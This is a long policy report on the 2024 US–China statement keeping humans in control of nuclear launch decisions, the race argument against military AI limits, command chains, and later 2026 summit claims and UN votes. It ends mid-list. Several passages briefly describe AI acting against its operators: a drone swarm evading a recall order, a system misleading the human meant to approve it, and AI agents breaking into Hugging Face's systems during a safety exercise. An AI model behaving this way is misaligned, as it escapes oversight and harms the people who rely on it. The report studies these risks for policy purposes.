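# The 2024 US–China Statement on Human Control of Nuclear Use Decisions, and the Argument That Competition With China Rules Out Limits on Military AI

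## The statement, the race argument and the terms needed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not artificial intelligence, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They met for 90 minutes during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. This report calls the quoted sentence the Lima statement. It takes up one line of a long document that also covers Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, trade and the drug trade.

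Beijing's summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China had never made such a statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step on a long-term strategic risk. The two governments had opened formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but BusinessLIVE reported that those talks had probably not covered nuclear decisions. The White House readout contains no procedure for checking that either side keeps to the statement.

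The two leaders agreed to less on military AI in general. They stressed the need to weigh the risks and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", which does not commit either country to keeping a person in any decision. The two countries may since have agreed to more. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

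### The race argument

The Lima statement matters outside nuclear policy because of the race argument, a common objection to limits on military AI. The argument is that a state must not limit itself, because its rival will not and would gain the advantage. It is usually made against the conventional limit, a rule requiring human control over the use of force with non-nuclear weapons. Applied to China, the argument is as follows.

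1. China will not accept limits on military AI.
2. If China does accept limits, it will cheat.
3. The side that keeps humans in the decision will be slower than the side that does not, and will lose.
4. So any limit that the United States adopts amounts to unilateral restraint.

If China either refused the rule or cheated on it, the United States would be alone in keeping it. The claim about speed explains why that would be a disadvantage. The argument needs that claim and at least one of the other two. If relying on human decisions were no disadvantage in combat, the United States could keep the rule whatever China did. If China accepted the rule and kept it, both sides would be equally slow and neither would gain. The premise about cheating also rests on an unstated assumption that the United States would not notice a breach until the damage was done. If it noticed sooner, it could drop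 the rule too.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the premise about speed on a podcast in March 2026. The Pentagon had just designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael described a scenario in which the United States had only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye. An autonomous counterattack, he argued, would carry little risk because it would happen in space against an incoming object.

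The missile case is persuasive, but it is about as favourable to autonomy as a case can be, because delay is fatal, the target is a missile and there are no bystanders. Very little follows from it about a drone that hunts people in a town, and Michael said that the military is writing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile case and for drone swarms, and he turned them down because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. (Anthropic disputes parts of his account.) That is an objection to writing rules in advance, and it would apply whatever China's military strength. The missile example doesn't depend on whether China would accept a limit or break one.

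### How a launch order travels

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. In the United States it starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that then track the missile. Under what the military calls dual phenomenology, the assessment that goes to the president draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing by Congress's research office, cites some estimates of about 250 separate systems in the whole architecture.

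If the sensors report an attack, the president joins an emergency call where his defense secretary and top commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describe the attack and the options. He can choose a ready-made war plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries near him, or ask for a new one if there is time. He then identifies himself with codes from a card he carries and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. The National Security Council put this rule of sole authority in writing in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

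A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think that, after the mechanical steps are subtracted, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning and decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness". But this time limit applies only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. The president can also wait, because US missile submarines might well survive a strike on American territory.

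In China, a group of top leaders must authorise any alert and any use of nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019). They sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. An order to launch land-based missiles probably goes from the commission's joint operations centre to the headquarters of the Rocket Force, which runs those missiles, then to a missile base, and down through brigade and battalion to a launch company. An automated command network lets headquarters skip levels, and officers can carry the order by hand if every communications link fails. In peacetime China keeps its warheads in a mountain depot in Shaanxi province, away from the missiles, and moves them only when the leadership raises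 the alert. Cunningham found no evidence that leaders have delegated launch authority in case an attack kills them.

China built this system to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, so its leaders did not have to decide quickly. That is changing faster than Cunningham foresaw when she estimated that working Chinese early-warning satellites were about a decade away. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report from that December, writes that Chinese satellites take about 90 seconds to detect an intercontinental missile after launch and that an alert takes three to four minutes to reach a command centre. That would give leaders a chance to order a counterstrike before the incoming warheads explode. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and think that it still stores nearly all of them apart from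 their launchers. If they are right, China can get quick warning of an attack but cannot yet launch most of its force quickly.

### Where AI could enter, and what human control requires

AI could enter this chain at almost every step. Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese interest in military uses ranging from command and communications to decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons. The nearest-term use is in warning, where software can combine readings from many sensors and distinguish real launches from false alarms. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom found researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, working on both. Several Chinese analysts hope AI will reduce false alarms and give leaders more time.

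Richter and Tom see a danger in that hope. Fusion merges the two confirmations that dual phenomenology keeps separate, and an officer with minutes to act may trust a single confident assessment. They rely mostly on published research, which shows what engineers are trying but gives little evidence of what the Rocket Force has installed. They say they cannot tell with high confidence whether China requires two confirmations before it fires.

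Further along the chain, software could draft strike options or check that an order is genuine. At the end, a machine could fire without human approval. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such an automated retaliation system.

Decision support is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions but leaves the formal choice to a person. When a state delegates a decision, the software's output is itself the order. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires under a delegated decision but not under decision support. The Lima statement covers only the nuclear use decision, meaning the choice to order a launch. Both governments could use AI in all the warning, analysis and planning that lead up to that choice and still comply with the statement.

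American policy covers more than the decision itself. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use, as the Congressional Research Service notes. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, repeated the promise while saying that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The two aims are compatible on paper, but how far they are compatible in a crisis depends on what "control" means.

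Human control here means that a person with the authority, information and time to decide makes the decision. Decision support leaves that authority in place but can still reduce the information and time. A president who has eight minutes and sees a single fused verdict has full authority but little information or time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised the same worry with VOA about commanders in general, who could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure if there are no clear limits. Governments differ on how much authority, information and time they require. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two sides still have to decide how much human participation would satisfy the Shenzhen agreement.

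### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone is not one, because a pilot chooses the target and fires. Military writers describe the human role by its place in the loop of sensing, deciding and shooting. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches a weapon that attacks by itself, and can stop it.

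Michael's other example on the podcast was a laser that shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. With an operator in the loop, the laser fires only if he presses a button, whereas with an operator on the loop, it fires unless he presses a button to stop it. An operator who is also asleep is neither in nor on the loop. The value of on-the-loop supervision depends on how much time the operator has to intervene, and he would have very little against a swarm that arrives in seconds.

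The level at which a human decides matters as much as whether the human is in the loop. A general can be fully in the loop when ordering an offensive in which each drone picks its own targets. Bessent's sentence about launching "major" operations would permit this, but a limit on conventional weapons that covered each use of force would forbid it.

### Three ways to lose control

People who warn about losing control of military AI mean at least three different things by it.

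One is accidental escalation, where a war starts or grows because a machine or a person misreads events. Richter and Tom report that in 2021 an expert writing in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. American critics of prompt launch similarly argue that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had launched in response to one of them within 30 minutes would have started a global nuclear war.

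Another danger is that political leaders gradually lose command of the military, keeping formal authority while officers or isolated units gain the real power to decide. China's missile submarines are the clearest example. If a submarine loses its link to Beijing, nobody can bring it an order by hand, and Cunningham notes that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider delegating launch authority in advance. Kristensen and colleagues think that Xi's purge of senior officers, including Rocket Force leaders, makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. This danger exists without AI, though software that selects what the leaders see could make it worse.

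The remaining sense is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, meant this when he wrote in a November 2026 essay, quoted by VOA, that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over machines a thousand times smarter than people. He was writing about society at large. A military example would be a drone swarm that evades a recall order to finish its mission.

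Different dangers call for different safeguards. More time and independent sensors help against false alarms, and locking warheads away helps against disobedient officers. Neither does much about a system that misleads the person who is supposed to approve its actions. This makes it hard to infer motive from the Lima statement. Xi could affirm human control because he fears a false alarm, because he fears the AI itself, or because he wants to keep the power to order a launch for himself.

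### What the evidence has to settle

The statement alone doesn't show whether Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI, or in what sense, because China already reserved the launch decision for its top leaders and gave up nothing by affirming it. Chinese writing for Chinese readers that names the danger without American prompting would be better evidence, and a decision to forgo something the PLA wanted would be better still. If that writing is mostly about false alarms and obedience and hardly mentions misbehaving machines, the concern is real but narrower than the headlines of November 2024 suggest.

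A good explanation of why the agreement covered only nuclear use has to identify a difference between nuclear and conventional weapons and show that it influenced the negotiators. Perhaps neither side expected to gain from letting a machine launch a nuclear missile, while both expected to gain from autonomous drones. Or perhaps the outgoing US president accepted the only commitment he could get. The record of proposals, votes and refusals can show which explanation is right. If Beijing rejected similar wording on conventional weapons, it deliberately limited the agreement to nuclear use.

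The statement contradicts the claim that China will accept no limit of any kind on military AI, but few people who use the race argument against conventional limits need a claim that broad. They need only claim that China will refuse limits that require it to give something up. Evidence against their argument would be a Chinese concession that significantly reduced its military capability, a workable way to detect cheating, or fighting in which the side that kept humans in the decision was not at a disadvantage because of it. If the nuclear promise required neither side to give up anything, their argument would be about as strong as it was before the statement.

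## What the leaders' statements say, from Lima in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting almost match on nuclear weapons but differ on military AI in general, at least in the version that Beijing published first.

### Two governments' accounts of Lima

China's foreign ministry published two accounts of the meeting on 17 November 2024, about three and a half hours apart. In the main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed the need" to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while in the White House account they affirmed that need. The Chinese readout has no sentence about military AI and omits the American wording on the risks and safety of AI systems.

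A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then listed the "common understandings" the presidents had reached. The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) gives this list, and its points on AI match the American text almost line by line. The presidents "affirmed" the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons and wanted a "prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain".

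So Beijing accepted both sentences. The ministry used both verbs within a few hours, which suggests that the difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" means little. The omission may mean slightly more. Xinhua, the state news agency, distributed the main readout in Chinese, and whoever shortened the AI paragraph for Chinese readers kept the nuclear sentence and cut the one about military AI. They may have thought it too vague to include, or preferred not to publicize even a soft promise about the PLA's technology.

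Xinhua's Chinese report from Lima, by 韩 and 杨, gives the nuclear clause as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". The clause ends a long sentence that begins with the two governments' talks on AI governance. It has no verb of its own meaning "affirm" or "stress", only 应 ("should").

Neither government's sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI. A short English item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added a reference to it, describing "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In both governments' texts the surrounding paragraph is about AI, so they presumably had AI in mind. But taken literally, the official wording would also rule out a launch by a much older kind of machine, such as a trigger wired to sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

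The close match is evidence that officials drafted the sentence together, because elsewhere the two readouts differ wherever the governments disagree. In the Chinese version, Biden said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", while in the White House version he opposed unilateral changes to the status quo "from either side". The White House version has Biden raising Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and the Chinese version has Xi saying there was no evidence for them.

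The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the two readouts and found that the American one largely repeated the previous year's, with the nuclear sentence as the notable addition. It also noted that the Mandarin text puts Xi's thoughts on relations with Washington in the first person, perhaps because officials copied them from his speech. The nuclear clause is outside those passages, in a part about what "the two heads of state" held in common, so it is good evidence that the governments agreed, but we can infer little from it about what Xi personally worries about.

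### What the words commit each side to

By using the verbs "affirm" and "maintain," both governments claimed that humans already controlled their launch decisions. Neither had to switch off a system or rewrite an order to comply.

"The need to" is weaker than a promise, because a government that acknowledges a need can later decide that another need was greater. The Chinese 应 is about as strong as the English "should".

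The statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It would still allow warning software to discard the harmless explanation of a radar track before the president hears of it, and planning and targeting software to offer him three strikes and no option to wait.

The statement also leaves a gap for dual-use missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Neither government promised that a person would decide to fire one with a conventional warhead, and the other side might not know which warhead it carried until it landed. A machine could therefore fire a conventional missile without violating the statement, leaving the opposing leader a few minutes to decide whether he was under nuclear attack.

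The readouts also don't define "human" or "control". Because the text uses "human" rather than "president", a leader could give launch authority to a submarine captain without breaching it. It is less clear whether a leader would breach it by turning on, during a crisis, a system that fires by itself if it detects nuclear explosions on his territory. Turning it on would be a human decision, but American and Chinese lawyers could cite the text in good faith to support opposite views on whether he kept control over the decision to use the weapons.

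The sentence on military AI is even weaker. Any programme whose managers thought about the risks could pass as "prudent and responsible". The sentence also covers only developing AI for military purposes, not using it in battle, which is where a conventional limit would apply.

### Sullivan's account and the legal status of the statement

After the meeting, Jake Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the readout would state the nuclear sentence "as an agreement", according to the White House transcript. The readout uses the verb "affirmed", which is a little weaker.

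Asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger of two countries with large arsenals and advanced AI "not being able to reach a meeting of the minds on basically anything". His advice was to "start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". On this account, the agreement mattered because the two governments had managed to agree at all. That is a modest claim from an official who had good reason to advertise a success in his last two months in office, and it fits the statement's text.

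He also separated nuclear risk reduction from arms control. Arms control is about how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding "mistake and miscalculation". He classed the Lima statement as risk reduction and said any further steps would depend on Beijing.

One reporter recalled that China had recently declined to sign a text from a conference in Seoul on AI and nuclear launches, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing's decision-making. When another reporter said the two sides had obviously negotiated the sentence in advance, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Biden and Xi had met in Woodside, California, a year earlier. So China's position changed between November 2023 and November 2024, though Sullivan gave no reason.

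The statement is only a political commitment. Nobody signed it, and each government published its own summary instead of a joint document. It isn't a treaty, which would need the consent of the US Senate. A state can bind itself under international law by a declaration, even a spoken one, if it shows that it intends to be bound, but affirming the need for human control doesn't show that intention. Neither side can verify the other's compliance, because inspectors would have to see launch procedures and command software, which are among each state's most closely guarded secrets.

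The remaining incentive to keep the commitment is reputation. In Lima, Xi said one lesson of four years of US–China relations was the need to "match words with actions", and the Chinese readout adds that China "has always honored its words". If he broke the commitment and the Americans found out, they could quote this back to him.

A reporter asked whether Trump, the incoming president, had given assurances that he would carry out the AI agreement, and Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." Renshaw and Hunnicutt of Reuters wrote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was not clear what the statement would lead to.

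### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September, produced a tariff deal and an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks. Officials had done preparatory work in trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published three days before the Washington summit, describes talks between the two teams.

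At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) paraphrases Xi as saying that the two largest AI powers have a responsibility to ensure this.

The Lima statement was about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Xi's phrase in Washington was about human control of AI itself. His phrase is wider than the Lima wording because it covers civilian AI as well as weapons, but looser because it does not reserve any particular choice for a person. For example, a drone that picks its own targets but returns when its operator recalls it is under human control in this sense, although no human decided whom it would kill. Xi's phrase most naturally describes preventing AI systems from acting against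 their operators' intentions. He did not coin it for Trump, since similar language appeared in earlier Chinese policy documents.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News found no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

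The incident channel would let one government warn the other that an AI system had caused, or might be about to cause, serious trouble. Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and technical staff would need to run the link. He thought the most likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without authorisation. Agents built on OpenAI models had done something similar to the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

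Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks a hospital offline. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, word of it should quickly reach both leaders. This safeguard is in one respect more useful than the Lima statement, which only requires that a president be the one who judges whether a strange signal is an attack or a malfunction, because it could help him make that judgment.

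A channel of this sort is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. His reason was that China is close enough in the AI race to believe it can catch up. If McGuire was right, a promise about conventional weapons eight weeks later would have been a surprising jump.

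Scott Bessent said more about the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Such an exchange would not require either side to adopt the other's practices.

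It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. VOA reported that analysts expected it to take place around or during the Shenzhen summit. The Korea Times' long account of that summit, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, has a line about AI guardrails but does not mention a session of the dialogue. A similarly named event, the US–China Political Dialogue, brought together party officials, businesspeople and academics in Beijing on 12 November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) does not mention AI, so that event should not count as the promised meeting.

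### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Xinhua's account, relayed by the Communist Party newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal rather than a joint commitment, and it does not mention military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, in the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged closer cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet released its own account when NDTV published that report.

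Trump described the AI conversation in several ways over the next two days. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good, and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At a White House press conference on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026) reported the Fox News and press conference remarks in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times. Trump did not mention weapons or military decisions in any of the three remarks.

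The military claim comes from Bessent alone. He told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rapid Response 47, a White House account on X, posted the quote with the clip, which was the closest the US government came to putting the claim in writing. VOA reported the following week that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more details and got no answer before it published.

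Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so he was in a position to know what was agreed. He also had a motive to play up the agreement, which he presented as one of the main achievements of a trip that, in The Korea Times' judgement, had produced few tangible victories. The two leaders may have discussed military decisions and Beijing preferred not to publicise it. Or Xi may have said his usual sentence about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described a general remark as a military one. The published texts fit both explanations, but Chinese confirmation of the word "military" would be strong evidence for the first.

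Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and this time the leaders produced a joint text. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four numbered points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. It does not mention AI. The leaders repeated an old line, "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on nuclear risks and proliferation. That wording is firmer than anything in the Lima statement, but it commits them only to talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a scathing commentary for Newsweek, pointed out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply.

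The main texts, with their exact words, are these.

| Date and place | Speaker and form | Exact words | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi, in the White House readout | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The nuclear use decision |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi, in the main readout by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The nuclear use decision |
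| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi, in the spokesperson's overview by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" | Nothing specific |
| 24 September 2026, Washington | Xi, as reported by The Business Times | "under human control" | AI in general |
| 10 November 2026, speech | Bessent, quoted by Sputnik | "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" | AI in general |
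| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Xi, paraphrased in English by Global Times | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | AI in general |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Xi, Putin and Trump, joint declaration published by Xinhua | "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" | Nothing; AI is absent |
| 20 November 2026, CNBC | Bessent, quoted by The Straits Times | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision involving AI |
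| 20 November 2026, CNBC | Bessent, same interview | "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions |
| 20 November 2026, CNBC | Bessent, same interview | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of major operations |

### "Any" decision or "major" operations

Bessent described the scope of the agreement in two incompatible ways in one interview. If humans must take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, an AI-controlled gun turret could not fire at even one drone without human involvement. If the rule covers only "major" actions, the turret could fire on its own, and so could a swarm of drones hunting trucks, as long as the hunt is not considered major.

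Bessent probably meant the narrower version. He used "major" twice, including when he summed up what "both sides agree", and CNBC had asked him about "major military actions". The broad version, a promise to put a person into every machine's decision, would also conflict with American plans. Pete Hegseth, whose title is now secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd noted. Bessent did not explain how that command would fit with such a promise.

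No one has said what makes an action major. The test could be the number of troops, the expected deaths or the importance of the target, and these give different results. Sinking a warship with one missile involves few troops but could start a war. Governments usually settle such questions by writing definitions and thresholds into a text.

"Involved" is also a weak word. A staff officer who forwards a plan from the software is involved in the operation, even if he has no authority to change the plan and no time to read it. Bessent even spoke of decisions "that SI makes", which means the machine decides and the person has some part in the decision. Although the Lima wording is narrow, it puts the decision under human control.

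The nuclear sentence is missing from the three-power declaration, where one would most expect a Trump administration that cared about it to repeat it. Its absence may not mean much, because Russia took no part in the Lima statement, and the three governments may have chosen the line that a nuclear war cannot be won because all of them had endorsed it before. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on that line in 1985, and all five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022. Croucher notes that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began to hint at using nuclear weapons. So leaders can repeat such a sentence for decades without being restrained by it. But once the leaders who agreed to an unsigned sentence have left office, little besides repetition can sustain it, and Biden left two months after Lima.

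The administration may have restated the nuclear sentence in another document. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Bessent spoke on CNBC of a "very robust discussion" in Shenzhen about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but that remark concerned the size of arsenals and was separate from what he said about AI. A nuclear launch would be a major military action by any definition, so if Bessent's account is accurate, Trump has accepted a version of the Lima rule, though only orally and only to the extent that a human must be "involved".

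## What each government proposed, signed and refused

In Lima, China accepted an idea that it had declined to endorse in Seoul about two months earlier. The United States made the first commitment on nuclear weapons, and China followed with a narrower one. Neither government has accepted a rule on conventional weapons that would require it to give anything up, and in 2026 the United States refused more openly than China did.

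### The talks before Lima

The United States first promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop throughout a nuclear decision. In 2023 it published a broader set of principles, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is a political text and is not legally binding. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, introduces it by weighing the technology's "substantial advantages and real dangers".

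Officials from the two countries briefly resumed nuclear arms talks in November 2023, the month of the Woodside meeting, but these stalled. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, Washington spent months pressing Beijing to end its long resistance to such talks, and a senior US official publicly complained about China's responsiveness. The Geneva talks on AI followed in May 2024.

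The two governments had separate channels for nuclear arms and AI, and neither channel is known to have produced the sentence that covered both subjects. Officials must have drafted it between the Geneva talks and the Lima meeting, but no public account describes how.

The Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment after the summit, so the three explanations for China's change of position are all based on circumstantial evidence.

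The first obstacle is Chinese suspicion of American motives. Chinese diplomats argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Beijing could have seen any American proposal on AI as part of the same campaign. But the restrictions were still in force when Xi agreed to the Lima statement, so they were not enough to prevent agreement. They may help explain why the statement's sentence on AI does not mention chips, models or testing.

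China may also have been holding out for a commitment against using nuclear weapons first. Its official policy is never to do so, and in 2024 its officials urged the other nuclear powers to adopt the same policy. To a government with that policy, such a commitment matters much more than one on human control of launch decisions. Yet Xi agreed to the statement on human control in Lima without getting any commitment on first use.

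Secrecy explains more of why China did not make the American promise. China has never formally detailed its arsenal. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that it had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, and Chinese academics called such Western assessments exaggerated. A state with a smaller force has good reason to keep a rival guessing about how it works. The American promise covers every step that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. By making the American promise, China would have made a claim about its warning satellites and command network, and American officials could have asked it to back that claim up.

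The Seoul text supports this reading. It used the longer American wording, which covered all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision. China refused that version in September 2024 and accepted a shorter one in November. China may also have preferred to make the promise with the United States as an equal, rather than as one of the signatories gathered by an American ally. Both motives could have played a part, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

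### Summits and votes

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments agree on non-binding principles. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the more detailed Seoul blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

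The pattern is different in United Nations votes on autonomous weapons, where the United States has moved from support to opposition and China has abstained. In November 2023 the United States voted for the first resolution on the subject in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and China abstained. In October 2026 the Assembly voted on a resolution in favour of negotiating rules. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States was one of five states to vote against it, with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China was one of nine that abstained, along with Iran and Saudi Arabia.

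The worldwide totals hardly changed between the two votes, but the resolutions were different. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, whereas the later one was about starting negotiations, so the change in the American vote looks larger than it was. Even so, the United States could have abstained, as China did, if it had wanted to keep its options open.

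| Date and forum | Text | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, REAIM summit, The Hague | General call to action on military AI | About 60 states endorsed it | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023, General Assembly disarmament committee | First resolution on autonomous weapons | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | For | Abstained |
| September 2024, REAIM summit, Seoul | Blueprint, with a clause on nuclear decisions | About 60 states endorsed it | Endorsed | Declined |
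| February 2026, REAIM summit, A Coruña | Principles for military AI | 35 of 85 states signed | Declined | Declined |
| 4 September 2026, UN expert group, Geneva | Elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons | Consensus | Joined | Joined |
| October 2026, General Assembly | Resolution for negotiations on autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| 21 November 2026, weapons convention review conference, Geneva | Mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Consensus | Joined, after resisting a binding treaty | Joined, after voicing support or willingness for one |

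In December 2025 the UN General Assembly also adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Such resolutions do not bind nuclear-armed states. Nearly a year later, Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that governments had found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but had not formally committed to renouncing one. By that strict standard, the Lima statement does not count as a commitment.

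### What China would ban

China's abstentions fit a position that it has worked out in some detail. In a working paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2022, it divided these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
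2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
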